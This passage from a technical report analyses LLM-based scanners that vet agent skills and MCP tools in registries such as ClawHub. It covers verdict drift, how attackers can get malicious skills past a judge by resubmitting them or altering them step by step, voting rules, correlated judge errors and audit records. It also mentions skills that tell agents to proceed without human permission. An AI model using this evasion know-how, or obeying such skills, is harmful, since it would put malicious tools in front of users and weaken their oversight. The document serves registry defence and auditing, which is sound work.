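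The baseline matters even more when changes cancel out. If 20 verdicts changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero, even if the update had permanently changed all 40. Zhang and Yang used repeat runs to separate noise from the effect of a version change. When they picked the top 30% of proposals with each version of a judge, 37% to 59% of the selection changed. Part of that was noise, and the version change added 12 to 35 percentage points.

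With several scans per version, the registry can identify individual tools whose verdicts have drifted. If a tool had a 50% chance of passing each scan under both versions, five blocks from the old version followed by five passes from the new one would occur only about once in 1,000 times. For McNemar's test, the registry should use the majority verdict from each set of five scans, because repeat scans of one tool are not independent evidence. Near-copies are not fully independent either. Skill-Inject reuses its attack instructions across skills, so one change in how a judge reads an instruction could flip several verdicts at once.

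Labels show whether the drift is an improvement. Suppose 24 of the 30 newly blocked tools are malicious and 6 are benign, while 2 of the 10 newly passed tools are malicious and 8 are benign. The new version catches 22 more malicious tools and blocks 2 fewer benign ones, although someone should review the two malicious tools it now passes. If all 30 newly blocked tools were benign, McNemar's test would give the same result, but the new version would be worse.

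An overall count can hide drift in one category. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured tendencies such as refusing harmful requests and found a change that an overall score would have missed. A scanner's results therefore need to be reported separately for each type of attack, and for skills and MCP tools if the scanner handles both.

The test set's size should depend on the smallest change that matters. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes reliably, but the smallest change took about 100 essays. Those judges gave numerical scores. A scanner that only passes or blocks a tool would probably need more items, because each verdict carries less information than a score.

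Measured drift also depends on which items are tested. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 48 proposals chosen for testing, the verdict changed for 12.5%, compared with 33% in the larger pool. A test set of obvious attacks and obviously harmless tools could similarly miss most of the drift. Recent real submissions, including ones that reviewers found difficult, would give a better estimate.

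Newer models may also have seen published test sets in training. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of older papers whose decisions were already public. It named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. A new judge might similarly recognise a well-known malicious skill and score better on it than on a new attack. A registry can reduce this risk by keeping part of its test set private and adding fresh cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also advises keeping test cases out of the judge's prompt and out of the data used to set the threshold.

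### Pinning an old version or updating

Pinning a scanner to one version of its model, prompt and rules makes this month's verdicts comparable with last month's and keeps the threshold meaningful. Publishers also benefit, since a skill that passed in March won't fail in April just because the registry changed its judge. But pinning doesn't remove run-to-run variation, which Ayyagari found even in judges whose versions stayed constant.

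The main drawback of pinning a scanner is that it becomes less effective as attackers develop new methods and study the fixed target. Better models may also catch attacks that the old one always misses. The evidence that newer models improve is fairly good but not uniform. Zhang and Yang measured the gap between each judge's scores for sound and flawed proposals. The gap grew from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 and from Gemma 3 to 4, narrowed slightly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and shrank by two-thirds in the Mistral update.

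Pinning a hosted model works only until the provider retires it. A registry can keep using an open model indefinitely if it stores the weights and serving software itself.

For most registries, it makes sense to pin the scanner's version between planned updates and run the old and new versions together before each switch. The old version's verdicts stay in force while the new one scans the same submissions. Reviewers then examine the disagreements, which is much less work than reviewing everything. They also check a sample of the skills that both versions passed, because an attack that both miss produces no disagreement. The overlap has to start well before the old model's retirement date to leave time for repeat runs.

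The cost of scanning roughly doubles while two versions of a scanner run side by side. At the prices Yang and colleagues used, scanning a skill with GPT-5.4 costs about 3 cents in Skill Scanner and 55 cents in AI-Infra-Guard.

After the switch, the catalogue still contains verdicts from the old version. A registry that scans only new submissions therefore holds them to a different standard from older ones. Rescanning a catalogue the size of the ClawHub collection, about 84,500 skills, would cost roughly $2,600 using Skill Scanner with GPT-5.4 as the judge, or about $34 with Qwen3.6. AI-Infra-Guard would cost roughly $47,000. A full rescan will also change some verdicts through noise alone, so a registry should repeat the scan before it removes a tool that previously passed.

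## Probability analysis of repeated submission, voting and thresholds

If a registry refuses a tool, its publisher can submit it again, and an attacker needs to pass only once. A registry can combine several scans into one decision or restrict resubmission, but both measures also affect honest publishers. The arithmetic below applies to both skills and MCP tools, although nearly all the measurements come from skills.

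### How the chance of a pass grows

Let p again be a tool's pass probability on one scan. If the scans are independent, all of n scans refuse the tool with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1, ten attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

| Pass probability of one scan | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
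| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

If a scanner refuses a skill 99% of the time, the skill has about a one-in-four chance of getting through at least once in 30 attempts.

The formula assumes that each attempt triggers a fresh scan. If the registry or the model's provider returns a stored answer instead, repeating the request does not help the attacker.

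There appears to be no published case of an unchanged tool passing in a live registry after an earlier refusal. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because registries rarely publish refused submissions, and a tool's listing doesn't show how many attempts it took. Owners have the opportunity to try on ClawHub. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* states that they can request a rescan of a flagged release, and it mentions no limit on requests.

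### Why the average miss rate is not enough

Suppose a scanner misses 20% of malicious tools in a single run. How many would get through in ten attempts depends on how the pass probabilities are spread among the tools:

| Pass probabilities of the malicious tools | Pass on the first attempt | Pass within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool has p = 0.2 | 20% | 89% |
| Half have p = 0.4 and half never pass | 20% | 50% |
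| A fifth always pass and the rest never do | 20% | 20% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes for this average. Retrying helps attackers most when every tool has some chance of passing, and it does nothing for a tool that always or never passes. The usual accuracy figures therefore give only a range for how many malicious tools would pass after repeated attempts. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed 7.0% of malicious skills in one run. With ten attempts each, between 7% and 52% of them could have passed.

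A registry can narrow the range by rescanning malicious tools that it has already refused. The share of these tools that would pass the second scan is 20% in the table's first case, 15% in the second and zero in the third. On the hardest set of real skills, at least half of the malicious ones passed one or more of AI-Infra-Guard's three scans, so that scanner is far from the extreme where resubmission does no harm.

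### Identical and altered resubmission

Resubmitting an identical file works only if the scanner's verdict varies between runs, so deterministic serving stops it. An altered file can get a different verdict even from a deterministic scanner. Each version has its own chance of passing, and later versions may have a better chance if the attacker learns from the refusals. Suppose the first version has a 5% chance of passing and each later one gains five percentage points. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is then 56%, compared with 23% if each had a 5% chance. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) concludes that a scanner that doesn't change gives an attacker unlimited tries to adjust an attack until it passes.

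Detailed scan reports make this trade-off worse. An honest publisher needs to know which sentence caused a refusal so they can fix it, but an attacker can use the same information to work out what to change.

### Majority, any-flag and all-flag rules

A registry that scans each submission three times must combine three verdicts into one decision. A majority rule lists the tool if at least two runs pass it, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. An any-flag rule refuses the tool if any run flags it, so the tool passes with probability p³. An all-flag rule refuses the tool only if all three runs flag it, so the tool passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)³.

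| Tool | One scan | Majority | Any-flag | All-flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, p = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Malicious, p = 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.216 | 0.936 |
| Honest, p = 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.729 | 0.999 |

A majority vote makes the more likely verdict even more likely. This helps catch a malicious tool that usually fails the scan, but it slightly raises the chance of passing for one that passes 60% of single scans. Adding runs raises that chance further, to about 75% with 11 runs.

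The any-flag rule reduces the pass rate of both malicious tools, but it refuses 27% of honest tools if each run wrongly flags 10% of them at random. The all-flag rule almost never refuses an honest tool, but it passes an attacker's tool if any of the three runs in a submission fails to flag it.

After ten submissions, the malicious tool with p = 0.1 has a 65% chance of being listed under a single scan, 25% under the majority rule and 1% under the any-flag rule. The tool with p = 0.6 is almost certain to be listed under the majority rule and has a 91% chance under the any-flag rule.

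Honest publishers can resubmit too. Under the any-flag rule with three submissions allowed, only 2% of honest tools would fail every time (0.271³), while the malicious tool with p = 0.1 would get through 0.3% of the time. A strict rule with a few retries can therefore produce fewer errors of both kinds than one scan with no retry, which rejects 10% of honest tools and passes that malicious tool 10% of the time. The malicious tool with p = 0.6 would still get through 52% of the time.

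These gains for honest publishers depend on false flags being random. A judge that misclassifies the way a skill logs in to its own service may flag the skill every time. If the same 10% of honest tools always fail, the any-flag rule refuses only that 10% instead of 27%, but resubmitting those tools never gets them accepted.

Voting also needs more runs than a registry might expect. Yagubyan measured how often a vote among a few of the chatbot judges' runs matched the majority of 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three runs, and reaching 95% took 11. For the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 runs did not reach 95%.

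At the prices Yang and colleagues used, scanning one skill 11 times with skill-vetter would cost about 1.3 cents with Qwen3.6 and $5.56 with GPT-5.4. A registry can save money by starting with three runs and adding more only when their verdicts differ.

### Cisco's consensus mode

In the consensus mode mentioned earlier, Cisco's Skill Scanner votes on individual findings instead of verdicts and keeps only those that appear in a majority of runs. Cisco's *FAQ* suggests three runs or another odd number.

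Consensus mode's two-of-three vote removes many false alarms because a mistaken finding often appears in only a few runs. A false finding that appears in 20% of runs survives the vote 10.4% of the time. But a true finding that appears in 40% of runs also becomes rarer, surviving 35.2% of the time. If only one of the three runs reports a hidden upload, the vote discards the only correct warning. In Snyk's repeated code searches, half of the models' additional findings appeared in just one of five runs, so a majority vote would have dropped them whether or not they were true.

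Voting on findings can also pass a skill that every run would have blocked. Suppose a malicious skill has three serious problems, any one of which is enough to block it, and each of three runs reports a different one. No finding has a majority, so the vote discards all three and the skill passes. If each problem has an independent 40% chance of appearing in a run, a single run blocks the skill 78% of the time. Voting on verdicts raises that to 88%, while voting on findings lowers it to 73%.

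Consensus mode puts only the model's findings to a vote, which limits both its benefit and its harm. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Skill Scanner with Qwen3.6 blocked 105 of the 591 benign skills. Its fixed rules alone blocked 71 of them, and consensus mode can't remove those blocks, so it could have corrected at most 34. The scanner also caught 843 malicious skills, of which the rules alone caught 320. The other 523 depended on the model, and consensus mode could miss them if the model's findings varied too much between runs. Since Skill Scanner's verdicts were fairly steady in the repeat test, the actual loss would probably be much smaller.

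The repeated runs are also less independent than separate reviews would be. Cisco's *Architecture* explains that the fixed rules' most serious findings become part of the model's input. If those findings mislead the model, they do so in every run. Cisco warns that consensus modes reduce noise but no configuration removes every wrong classification.

### Shared errors and different models

Repeated runs of one judge can't correct a mistake that the judge usually makes. Different models might, but only if they make different mistakes.

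Suppose three judges each miss 10% of malicious tools. If their errors are independent, the any-flag rule passes 0.1% of malicious tools, because all three judges must miss the same tool, and the majority rule passes 2.8%. Now suppose that 5% of malicious tools fool every judge and so pass on the first attempt, while each judge independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each judge still misses 10% overall, but the any-flag rule now passes 5.0% and the majority rule 5.8%.

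Researchers summarise this overlap as a number of effective votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured ρ for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which judged 400 pairs of chatbot answers. The correlation was 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, because pairs of models from different companies had about the same error correlation as pairs of Gemini models.

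Judges on larger panels also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to decide how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from or contradicted the other. On 1,000 items, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote beat the best single judge by only 0.2 percentage points, and on two other sets of items the best judge beat the panel.

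Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which those people disagreed. Some unanimous "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. A skill that steals passwords leaves less room for interpretation, so scanner panels could do better. However, nobody has measured how strongly judges' errors correlate on malicious tools.

Mixing strong and weak models gives more varied votes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-model panel was still more accurate, at 93.3%. On 300 pairs from a dataset on answer safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the three-model panel. Weak judges are more of a problem under an any-flag rule, because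 a false alarm from any one judge is enough to reject a legitimate tool.

Changing what a model is asked to look for may improve detection more than changing the model. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined instructions that loosen human oversight, such as telling an agent to proceed without permission. The best configuration of Skill Scanner or SkillSpector had an F1 of 0.36 at finding them. GPT-5.4, the model behind the scanners' own analysis, reached 0.65 when the researchers asked it specifically about such instructions. The comparison is a little unfair to the scanners because they mainly look for malicious behaviour, and these instructions can be harmless. But it suggests that three models given the same narrow question could all overlook the same thing.

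Scanners that look for different kinds of evidence disagree far more than judges do. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. VirusTotal checks files against antivirus engines, ClawHub's static analysis looks for known patterns, and SkillSpector mainly assesses what a skill's instructions and permissions allow.

| Rule | Skills flagged |
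|---|---|
| At least one scanner flags the skill | 52.8% |
| At least two scanners flag it | 9.6% |
| All three scanners flag it | 0.69% |

ClawHub's final review called 206 of the skills malicious. SkillSpector had flagged only 14 of them and had no result for the other 192, which the researchers counted as no flag. A rule requiring all three scanners to flag a skill would therefore have caught at most 14. A rule requiring any one flag would have caught 156, but it would also have rejected 36.6% of the 41,743 skills that the review called clean. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the final verdict came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. Majority voting is a poor way to combine specialized scanners, because two that don't look for a problem can outvote the one that does. A registry could instead block a skill on a confirmed malware match alone and review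 a skill that has a warning about broad permissions.

### Binding refusals and near-copies

The simplest defence against identical resubmission is to make a refusal binding. The registry stores a fingerprint of the refused files, a short code computed from their contents, and refuses any later submission with the same fingerprint without scanning it again. The attacker's chance of success then stays at p however often they resubmit the files. The rule also has to cover rescan requests, which would otherwise give the attacker the same extra chances.

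The fingerprint should leave out the skill's listed name and author. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from one set of malicious skills from public registries by comparing file paths and contents without the registry's own records. The set shrank from 703 skills to 193, so many malicious skills are evidently exact copies.

A binding refusal also makes false alarms permanent. If one scan wrongly refuses 10% of honest tools, the publishers of those refused tools can no longer get a correct verdict by resubmitting, so they need a way to appeal to a person. Refusals should lapse when the registry replaces the scanner, or an improved model's verdicts will never replace the old model's mistakes. Attackers can evade the rule by changing a single character in a tool, which gives it a new fingerprint.

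Matching near-copies makes small edits less useful. The registry measures how much text a new submission shares with refused ones and treats a close match as a continuation of the earlier case. This catches superficial changes but doesn't show whether an edit removed the problem. For example, the skill that summarises spreadsheets and secretly uploads the file would be almost identical to a corrected version without the upload instruction. If the attacker had made it by copying and altering a harmless skill, it would also be almost identical to that original.

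Copying is also common among honest publishers. *I read 47,094 ClawHub skills so your agent doesn’t have to* found nearly 7,000 skills whose text exactly matched another skill's, including one template that different authors had republished 57 times. If the scanner wrongly refused one copy, automatic matching could lead it to refuse all the others too. When a tool nearly matches a refused one, it is therefore better to show a reviewer the differences than to refuse the tool automatically.

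### Retry limits and new accounts

Suppose a registry allows each publisher three attempts at a tool. An attacker with p = 0.1 then has a 27% chance of success, compared with 65% for ten attempts. But ten accounts with three attempts each give the attacker 30 attempts, which raises the chance to 96%. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) similarly argues that, for language-model services in general, retries undo the advantage of a defence unless the service can link the requests or make further attempts costly.

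Registries can link accounts through payment details or verified identities, and can charge a fee or impose a waiting period. A fee stops a purely profit-seeking attacker only if it exceeds the expected gain from one attempt. If a listed malicious skill is worth $1,000 to the attacker and the probability p that an attempt succeeds is 0.1, the fee would have to exceed $100, which would also drive away most hobbyists. Lowering p to 0.01 through better scanning would reduce this threshold to $10.

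Bans give publishers more to lose, and OpenClaw can remove publishing access for policy violations. But a refusal alone doesn't prove abuse, and a registry that bans publishers after several refusals will ban some honest ones whose tools the scanner repeatedly misclassifies. Several scanners are also open source, so an attacker can test a skill privately before submitting it, and submission limits don't count those attempts.

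### Sending the middle to human review

With three scans, a registry can list tools that pass every time, refuse those that fail every time, and send mixed results to a human reviewer. The probability of a mixed result is 3p(1 − p), so a tool goes to review 27% of the time if p = 0.1 and 72% if p = 0.6. If reviewers catch 90% of the malicious tools they see, a malicious tool with p = 0.6 is listed 29% of the time, compared with 65% under the majority rule. One with p = 0.1 is listed 2.8% of the time under either rule.

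The drawback is that reviewers would have to check many benign tools. A benign tool with a 10% chance of a false flag per scan also has a 27% chance of needing review, and benign tools far outnumber malicious ones. On ClawHub, the middle band was the "suspicious" verdict, which went to 25,504 skills, or 37.8% of those Koc and colleagues studied. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 4,250 hours. The final judge reported medium or low confidence on 12.9% of all skills, so reviewing only those would take about 1,450 hours. But a model's stated confidence may not predict which verdicts would change on another run.

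Many of these cases are hard for people too. One "suspicious" skill, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. It does what it promises, but it includes poorly disclosed ways to send commands without clear access control. A reviewer has to decide whether to refuse it, request better documentation or accept the risk. Attackers can overload reviewers by submitting many borderline tools, and a tired reviewer who sees mostly harmless skills may start approving them too quickly.

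### Setting thresholds from costs

A threshold should depend on how likely a tool is to be malicious and on how much each mistake costs. Let q be the probability that a tool is malicious, given its scan results. Listing it has an expected cost of q times the harm from a malicious tool. Blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − q times the harm from refusing an honest one. Blocking is cheaper when

q / (1 − q) > cost of a false block / cost of a missed attack

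If one tool in 630 is malicious, as in the large collection described earlier, a flag from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 raises q to about 2.3%. Blocking every flagged tool is then worthwhile only if a missed attack does at least 43 times as much harm as a false block. A skill that steals passwords may well do that much harm.

A stricter scanner can be much harder to justify. With Qwen3.6, Skill Scanner caught about two percentage points more of malicious skills than skill-vetter did, but it blocked nearly three times as many benign ones. At the same ratio of one malicious tool in 630, Skill Scanner would refuse roughly 3,400 more benign tools than skill-vetter for each additional malicious one it caught. The real number is probably lower, because the benign skills in the test were harder to classify than average.

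Human review is a third option besides listing and blocking. Suppose a missed attack costs $5,000, a false block costs $50, and a reviewer who is always right costs $10 per tool. Listing is cheapest when q is below 0.2%, blocking is cheapest above 80%, and review is cheapest in between. A tool that skill-vetter flags (q = 2.3%) would therefore go to review, and one that it passes (q of about 0.01%) would be listed.

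This method relies on uncertain inputs. Nobody knows the average harm from a malicious skill, and a judge's score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of tools with that score are malicious. Resubmission also changes q. If attackers submit each malicious tool ten times and honest publishers submit once, malicious submissions rise from one in 630 to about one in 64, and a flag raises q to about 19%. The registry should also count as a miss every malicious tool that eventually gets listed, including those that pass only after resubmission.

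### Errors from routine rescanning

Many registries will want to rescan listed tools, but each rescan is another chance to wrongly flag an honest publisher's tool. If each daily scan has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest tool and the runs are independent, the tool's chance of being flagged at least once in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or 31%. In a catalogue the size of the one Koc and colleagues studied, the scanner would wrongly flag about 67 tools a day. With weekly scans, each tool's yearly chance would fall to about 5%.

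Rescanning is also likely to remove malicious tools that passed by chance. A tool with a 20% chance of passing each scan has only a 4% chance of passing two more. The registry gets most of this benefit by running the extra scans before it lists the tool, when no user has installed it.

A registry can avoid most accidental removals by requiring a second scan to confirm each flag. If every honest tool has a 0.1% chance of being flagged per scan, confirmation lowers its yearly chance of removal from 31% to about 0.04%. But the same average could come from 1% of honest tools having a 10% chance per scan and the rest having none. The scanner would then flag only about 1% of honest tools during the year, but nearly all of those would also fail a confirmation scan at some point. Such tools need a reviewer's decision that stays in force until the tool or the scanner changes.

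## What registries publish and what an audit record needs

When a listed tool turns out to be malicious, an auditor has to work from whatever records the registry kept. ClawHub's documentation and public scan pages show what one large registry keeps and how often its scanning process has changed.

### ClawHub's changing scanners

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, would scan every skill on ClawHub. According to the announcement, ClawHub packed a skill's files into a ZIP archive, added a file with the publisher's details and version history, and computed the archive's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of its contents. If VirusTotal already had a language-model verdict for that hash, ClawHub used it. Otherwise ClawHub uploaded the archive, and a Gemini-based tool called Code Insight read it. ClawHub automatically approved "benign" skills, put a warning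 on "suspicious" ones and blocked downloads of "malicious" ones.

The stored verdict applied only to an identical archive. Because the archive included the version history, the same files uploaded as a new version would presumably get a new hash and a new run of the model. ClawHub also rescanned every active skill daily, but OpenClaw didn't specify whether this reran the model or looked up the old verdict. Rerunning the model would flag some harmless skills by chance, while a lookup would repeat its first answer indefinitely.

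ClawScan, OpenClaw's own system, later took over the decision. IT Brief New Zealand reported that an OpenAI Codex agent receives the results of three scanners, and that ClawScan weighs them with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. OpenClaw also published ClawScan as open-source software with a "clawhub" profile, which it says matches the production set-up. The profiles in OpenClaw's 24 June and 17 July releases differ, and its current documentation lists another combination.

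| 2026 | Scanners | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| February | VirusTotal | Code Insight |
| June profile | SkillSpector, VirusTotal, fixed rules | ClawScan with GPT-5.5 |
| July profile | SkillSpector, fixed rules | ClawScan with GPT-5.5 |
| Current documentation | SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard | ClawScan |

The changes may have been less orderly than the table suggests. An undated earlier version of OpenClaw's audit page lists AI-Infra-Guard and VirusTotal together, with VirusTotal reduced to "telemetry" as input for ClawScan.

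Some rules are temporary too. AI-Infra-Guard 0.2.1 can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent releases a fix. The same skill could pass a month later with its files unchanged, and only a record of the rule that rejected it would explain why.

### Conflicting results, rescans and appeals

When ClawHub's scanners disagree, ClawScan's verdict prevails. AI-Infra-Guard supplies evidence but can't block a skill by itself, and SkillSpector's findings appear as advice.

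The scanners may also be checking for different things. On the ClawHub page for a skill called clawhub-manager, VirusTotal's summary describes a legitimate utility with no evidence of malicious intent, while ClawScan's review warns users not to run one of the skill's test scripts because it might actually publish something. Both can be right, since a skill written without malicious intent can still do damage.

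Human moderators can overrule the scanners. For plugins, which are packages that extend OpenClaw itself, OpenClaw's *HTTP API* describes three manual states: approved, quarantined and revoked. Every change creates an entry in an internal log. The public sees a short reason code such as "manual:quarantined", so an outsider can tell that a person intervened but not why.

It is less clear what happens when two ClawScan runs disagree. According to OpenClaw's *CLI*, the current reference for ClawHub's command-line program, owners can rescan a published version and write the result back to it. The latest result therefore seems to count, so an owner could turn a warning into a pass by running another scan. This may not work for a blocked skill, because the command is for published versions.

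It is unclear whether ClawHub still limits rescans. OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, from the May 2026 release, describes "limited" rescans, and the rescan command then reported how many requests remained for the version. The current reference describes a different command and mentions no limit, although the server may still enforce one.

A limit for each version would be weak protection anyway, because an owner can publish identical files again by specifying a new version number. The publishing command normally skips files that ClawHub already has, but OpenClaw documents this kind of resubmission, analysed earlier, as an ordinary feature. According to the May documentation, a publisher's GitHub account must also be at least a week old, which slows down an attacker who needs new accounts but doesn't stop one who prepared them in advance.

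ClawHub stores a scan report for each submitted version, and the owner can download it even if ClawHub blocked the version. The public can look up results for older versions. But OpenClaw describes no public history of repeated scans of the same version, so users may be unable to tell a skill that passed on its first scan from one that passed on its fifth.

The appeals process has also changed. An older edition of OpenClaw's *HTTP API* let owners appeal a flag on a skill, with one open appeal at a time, and required moderators to write a note when they accepted or rejected the appeal. The later edition omits those functions. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* now offers an appeal form to people with banned or disabled accounts. It tells the owner of a blocked version to download the scan results, fix the problem, raise the version number and upload again.

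That advice works if the skill has a real fault or poor documentation. If the scanner is wrong, there is nothing to fix, and uploading again only gives the publisher another chance at a pass. OpenClaw lifts holds after it confirms a false positive, but publishers need a clear way to ask for that check.

### A public verdict page

A ClawHub page from April 2026 gives ClawScan's verdict on version 1.0.0 of "Cisco Systems", a skill that contains background information about the company.

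| Field | Entry | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Benign | Gives the result to compare with a new scan |
| Date | 23 April 2026, 6:07 PM | Narrows down which scanner was in use, but has no time zone |
| Confidence | High | Can't be converted into a pass probability |
| Model | gpt-5-mini | Identifies the model family, but not a dated snapshot |
| Summary | Instructions only, with no credentials or installation | Anyone can compare it with the files |
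| Five review dimensions | All "ok", each with an explanation | Gives specific claims to check |

The explanations are the most useful part. ClawScan reported that the skill has no code files, requests no passwords and doesn't tell the agent to read local files. Anyone can download version 1.0.0 and confirm this in a few minutes without using a language model. The page also includes a warning that the skill's source is unknown and its financial figures need checking.

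An outsider could not repeat the scan. The page has no content hash, prompt, rule version or sampling settings, and it doesn't show whether the verdict came from one run or several. Someone could send the files to GPT-5 mini with a new prompt, but a different answer might come from the prompt, an update to the model or ordinary variation between runs. The confidence label is weak evidence of a stable verdict, because the same model's labels varied between runs in the homework-grading test.

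The open-source release of ClawScan partly fixes this. It includes the prompt and the required answer format, saves each scanner's raw output, and records errors and the commands it ran. A researcher can therefore run the July profile many times and measure how often its verdict changes. But by default ClawScan runs in a software container labelled "latest", whose contents can change, so the researcher should also record the container's hash. Reproducing a current ClawHub verdict would require a newer profile than July's, because the current audit also uses AI-Infra-Guard.

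### npm, JFrog and the official MCP registry

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, introduced scanning at publication in July 2026. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, npm scans each new package before anyone can install it, which typically takes about five minutes. It then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. Holding doubtful packages is the middle option recommended earlier for tools with mixed results. GitHub doesn't specify whether a language model takes part, so npm is evidence about procedure and not about how consistent such models are.

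npm also asks for an explanation in advance. Publishers of legitimate packages that resemble malware, such as security-testing tools, must declare this and include a plain-text file describing the intended use. Later versions can't drop the declaration. A reviewer then sees the same explanation each time, and npm keeps it with the package. ClawHub has used something similar. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *CLI* let publishers attach a note for ClawScan explaining unusual behaviour, and ClawHub stored the note with the version.

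JFrog sells companies software for running private package repositories. Its *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a test version of a scanner that combines fixed rules with several language-model agents and classifies each skill as safe, suspicious or malicious. The scanner stores a severity, a confidence level and the supporting evidence for every finding so that auditors can examine them later. These records are a good basis for human review, but JFrog's list of result details doesn't include the model or its version. Without those, an auditor might be unable to tell drift from random variation between runs.

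The official MCP registry has no scan verdicts because it leaves scanning to others. If an MCP server's code is on npm, npm will scan the package. But some MCP servers run on their owners' machines and send tool descriptions over the internet, so no package registry receives the text the agent reads. A marketplace that scans such a server needs to save the descriptions it received, because the owner can change them later.

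### Three levels of reproducibility

"Reproducible" can mean three different things for a scan.

| Level | What an auditor can do | Where it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Run the saved input again and get identical output | Self-hosted open models with deterministic serving |
| Statistical replication | Run the scan many times and get about the same share of passes | Self-hosted models, and hosted ones that are still available |
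| Checkable record | Compare the saved findings with the saved files | Any model, even after its retirement |

Exact replay gives the strongest evidence about what the scanner did, but it depends on the deterministic serving described earlier.

Statistical replication is realistic for hosted models but depends on how many runs the registry recorded. Suppose the registry recorded five passes out of five, and an auditor later gets four passes in 20 runs. If all 25 runs came from the same unchanged scanner, the chance that the nine passes would include all five original runs is 126 in 53,130, or about 0.2%. The auditor can conclude that something has changed or that the registry selected its runs.

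If the registry had recorded only one pass, the same four passes in the auditor's 20 runs would not be surprising. Five of the 21 runs would be passes, so the first run would be a pass by chance about 24% of the time. Even if none of the auditor's runs passed, that chance would be about 5% (1 in 21). When a registry stores only one verdict, an auditor therefore has almost no way to challenge it statistically.

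A record is checkable if a reader can confirm the finding without running the model. One ClawScan example uses a deliberately malicious skill, published by Trail of Bits, that claims to summarise a data file but also prints the user's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords. SkillSpector reported the line of code and its location, line 100,014 of a script. Few people would read that far, but anyone can open the file at that line and check. Cisco's scanner found nothing wrong with the same skill in a sample run from the July release, which is another reason to keep the evidence as well as the verdict.

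A reviewer can confirm that the line cited in a finding exists and does what the finding claims, but can't establish that the named model wrote the finding. A "benign" verdict is harder to check than a "malicious" one, because the reviewer has to read every file to confirm that nothing is wrong.

Registries that use hosted models should aim for a checkable record and store enough runs for statistical replication while the model is available. Exact replay is worth the extra effort mainly for registries that already run an open model, and they also need to keep the evidence.

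### An example record

Suppose a publisher submits the spreadsheet skill from the opening example to a registry that scans everything three times. A useful record might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Submission | sheet-summary 1.0.3, account 4471, 2 December 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| Hash of the files | 7c1e…a904 |
| Other input | Listing text, publisher's note and account history, with hash 52b0…17fe |
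| Scanner and rules | Scanner 3.2.0, rule set 118, vulnerability list of 1 December |
| Prompt | Full text of template 41, and hash e3d9…60c2 of the completed prompt |
| Model | example-judge-2026-09-14 |
| Sampling | Provider's fixed temperature, no seed, high reasoning effort |
| Serving | Hosted service, system fingerprint fp-81c, no stored answers |
| Run 1 | 58.5 points, "do not install" |
| Run 2 | 45.5 points, "caution"; no mismatch finding |
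| Run 3 | 58.5 points, "do not install" |
| Raw output | Complete text of all three runs, with files opened and any errors |
| Threshold and combining rule | Block above 50 points; send mixed verdicts to a reviewer |
| Earlier attempts | 1.0.2 on 30 November: three blocks, refused; one sentence differs |
| Human decision | Reviewer 12 refused it: line 38 of SKILL.md uploads the user's file |

The registry needs separate hashes for the files and for everything else that the judge read. ClawHub's February arrangement put both in one archive, so the same files could have a different hash under each version. A hash of the files alone would reveal exact copies, but it wouldn't show why two copies got different verdicts if one publisher had added a persuasive note or had a worse moderation history.

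An auditor can use a prompt's hash to check whether a given text is the original prompt, but can't recover the prompt from the hash. The registry should therefore store the full text, even if it publishes only the hash.

For a self-hosted model, the serving details include the weights' hash, the number format, the type of chip, the serving software and whether batch-invariant mode was on. For a hosted model, the provider's fingerprint may be the only detail available. The registry should write "unknown" where it lacks information, since an empty field might look like a default setting.

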